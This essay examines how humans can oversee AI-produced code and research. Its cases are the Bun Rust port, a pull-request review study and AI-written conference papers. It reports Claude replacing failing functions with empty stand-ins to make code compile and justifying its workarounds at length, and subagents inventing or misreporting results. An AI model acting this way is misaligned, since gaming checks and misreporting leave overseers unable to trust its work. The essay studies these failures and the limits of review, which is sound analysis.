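Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release Anthropic model to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and after 11 days Sumner merged the translation into Bun's main code, adding just over a million lines. He thinks three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year.

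At ten lines a minute, reading a million lines takes 42 working weeks, so Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite to decide whether to merge the port. The tests are written in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, so the same ones could run on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite ran about 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only when the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running.

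He also had at least two other copies of Claude review each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. They found real bugs. In one case, the new code had compiled without errors, but it called a library to close a connection and then immediately freed memory that the library would use again a moment later. Sumner also read a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side himself, partly to see whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

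When the same mistake kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He wanted every part of the program to compile, but Claude achieved this by replacing the failing functions with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Treating a long explanation as a sign of bad work makes sense for a translation, where the original shows that a plain version exists. On a task where even the best solution needs a long justification, the same rule would lead reviewers to reject good solutions.

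Checking continued after the merge, which did not release the port to the public. Automated tests ran 100 billion generated inputs through Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, and led to about 15 fixes. Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, and according to Sumner hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a Bun version number that wasn't yet public in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the Rust version. Prisma, a database company, had found that the old version's database connections stopped working after a pause. One of its engineers told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same situation perfectly.

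### Nineteen known regressions

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that worked before the port but not after it). His team had fixed them all, and he explains four of them.

One bug came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. It performs an operation and checks the result. Zig always runs the operation, but the Rust compiler removes this kind of check from the finished product, including the operation inside it. The feature therefore worked in the developers' test builds and failed for some users.

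Another fault arose because the Rust code used 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. The 64 was marked in a comment as a placeholder until a later phase. It cut the number of long file names Bun could keep track of from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Of the other two faults, one made Bun crash on certain text with an odd number of bytes, and the other made it print a stray "r" after package names.

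An engineer who knew both languages could understand any of these faults in a few minutes. The stand-in was even labeled in plain English. The difficulty was the volume of code, since the faults were scattered through a million lines.

Reading a sample of the code would probably not have found the 19 faults. If each fault sat on a single line and a reviewer read a random 1% of the code, the chance of seeing any of them would be 17%. A reviewer who read 3,000 random lines and found nothing wrong could be 95% confident that fewer than one line in a thousand was faulty, but the whole program could still contain about a thousand faults. Sampling can show that work is mostly good, which may be enough to decide to continue with it, but it can't rule out a serious fault.

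The true number of regressions is probably higher than 19. The first stable release with the Rust code, Bun 1.4, came out after Sumner's count, and the next update, Bun 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues. Some of those may be old problems or faults in new features, so we can't tell how many the port caused. Sumner also reports that the Rust version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. He was describing his employer's product, but accepting the port was reasonable on this evidence.

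A port is an unusually easy case, though, because the old program already shows what the new one should do, just as a tablebase already contains the right chess moves. A new feature has no earlier version to compare it with.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

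The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues' more cautious estimate of AI's own effect is about 1.5 times. By the end, the company was labelling roughly 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The total had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing had grown to only 1.5 times. The percentages in the study imply roughly the following:

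| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that went through without a human comment quadrupled. Automated review covered many of these changes, and the share of pull requests it covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

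He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and received about 9% more human comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision.

The 20% measures calendar time rather than time spent reading, so it doesn't show that AI-written code is harder to understand. A pull request that waits two days in a busy reviewer's queue counts as two days even if the review takes ten minutes. He and colleagues think the delay shows a bottleneck in human reviewing. The extra comments might mean that reviewers had more trouble following the code, or only that they were more interested in it. The study doesn't show which, and the company may also have used its AI label more on some kinds of work than on others.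 Overall, there is strong evidence that reviewers have more to review, but only slight evidence that they need to review it in more depth.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, stayed level or fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. It was also a weaker sign of quality by the end, because the company had begun to let AI approve some changes automatically.

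The missing human reviews could have let through many bad changes without increasing reverts, because developers revert a change only when someone notices a fault, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. For example, if 4 in every 100 changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, the revert rate is 2%. If 8 in every 100 are faulty and developers revert a quarter of them, the rate is still 2%. People who no longer read most of the code might well notice a smaller share of the faults.

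Alternatively, human reviewers may never have caught many faults. In that case, reducing their work would not change the revert rate, and the old reviews were less useful than people supposed.

The rise in bug fixes is some reason for concern. As developers used more AI, their bug-fix pull requests rose to 2.6 times the earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were a little more likely to open a bug fix, but also a little more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have just been busier.

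He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but say they can't rule out slower problems, such as code becoming hard to maintain. That seems right, because the flat revert rate makes it unlikely that the company was accepting many changes that obviously broke things. It is weak evidence about faults that take a year to appear, or security holes that nobody has tried to use. The company would learn more about the quality of its code from having engineers carefully examine a random sample of the changes that nobody had commented on than from the revert rate.

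### Two research papers and their best-informed reviewers

Software sometimes fails in ways that users notice, but a bad research paper can go unread for years. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the people who knew most about a question to judge an AI's answer to it.

They took the main research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One question was whether developers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to extra computers. Researchers who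 had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both reviewers rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality got a 2 and the one on changing data got a 1. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the question about changing data.

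Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on changing data, objected most strongly to its main claim, that no signal from inside the model could work. The agent had based this on trying a few such signals and finding that they didn't work. He also recognised that the paper's recommended method copied all or part of earlier work, and noticed that the main text and an appendix described different tests.

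David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, wrote that the agent seemed to have picked the five personality traits by hand. The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, so the measure might show only that the model had learned the vocabulary. He also couldn't see what the approach was good for, since it did no better than a rival method in the paper's own results.

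Kirgis and colleagues say that this kind of grading takes days, but they don't give a figure in hours. If so, reviewing a paper may take about as long as the agent took to produce it, whereas Leike's conference reviewers needed only about 1% of the authors' time. The difference arises because agents made the papers much faster to produce without a matching drop in the time needed for careful review, not because the papers were too deep for the reviewers.

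### What a non-expert could have noticed

Readers can recognize some of these faults without special knowledge. Anyone who finds the relevant step in the paper can see that four failed attempts don't prove something impossible. The circular measure takes a sentence or two to explain. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, and the one on personality had no graphs of its results.

Readers need background knowledge to spot other faults. A reader who hadn't studied the earlier methods couldn't have known that the agent had copied them. Africa's question about what the approach was for also depends on knowing what people in the field want to do, which is close to Wentworth's point about knowing what to ask. Still, the obstacle is mostly inferential distance, since an expert could show the layperson the earlier paper and point to the matching method.

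Both reviewers thought the writing was terrible, which made the faults harder to find than to understand. Africa called it "dense and heavily hedged". One possible reason, based on Kirgis and colleagues' logs, is that the agents usually responded to criticism from AI reviewers by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of trying something new. One AI reviewer complained about a forty-line passage in which the agent argued with imaginary critics. The text became harder to read because of weak research rather than deep ideas.

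In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers should stop paying attention to prose, because AI can now supply any amount of competent text, so length and polish no longer separate good work from bad. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a small example of this problem, in which an AI-written literature review seemed competent at first but had left out eleven of the papers it was supposed to cover. Anyone with the list of papers could have found the omissions by checking titles, without understanding the papers.

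We can't learn much about L(g) from the two rejected papers, because the reviewers knew far more about the questions than the agents did. To test depth, we would need an agent that reached a correct answer the original authors had missed. We could then see how long it took to convince them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, so they may eventually find such an agent.

### Tests and reviews by the same system

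If people can't read everything, AI could write the tests and do the reviewing. The cases so far give some support for this. Claude's reviewers found memory errors in Claude's translation of Bun. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, subagents (helpers that the main agent directed) invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. The AI reviewers of the two papers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints.

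But both of those papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, so the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers can recognise good research. One outside AI tool even recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

The larger worry is that copies of a model will miss the same faults. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers together miss 4%, and ten miss about one fault in ten million. Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a gap in the model's knowledge, so every copy misses the same 10% of faults. Two copies together then miss about 11%, and ten still miss 10%.

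Nobody has measured this figure for the Bun port, but there is some evidence that AI reviewers tend to make the same criticisms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. Some of that agreement may be because both reviewers were right. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a survey from a trial at the AAAI conference, 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Most respondents still found the reviews useful.

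Tests have the same weakness if one system writes both the program and the tests. A model that wrongly treats two functions as equivalent may write a test with the wrong expected answer, or leave out the input on which the functions differ. The program will then pass. Bun's test suite was better evidence because it existed before the port and described a program that people were already using.

Who wrote a test matters less if something outside the AI system determines the right answer. An AI could write a million new tests for the Rust version of Bun, and engineers could run them all on the Zig version to see what the correct results are. A crash is also a failure no matter who chose the input that caused it. A failed test is therefore strong evidence of a fault even if the overseer doesn't trust whoever wrote it, but the value of a passed test still depends on the choice of what to test.

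That choice is much harder to judge when the problem is depth. Suppose an agent invents a new method of encryption, and the engineer reviewing it isn't a cryptographer. The engineer can run the agent's tests on a million messages to check that each one decrypts correctly, but those tests can't show that nobody will find a way to read the messages without the key. The engineer could study one page of the design for as long as they liked and still not know whether the method was secure, and more tests by the same agent would mostly check for problems it had already thought of. To trust the method, they would need either a proof that a program could check, with assumptions they had reason to believe, or evidence that cryptographers had tried hard to break it and failed.
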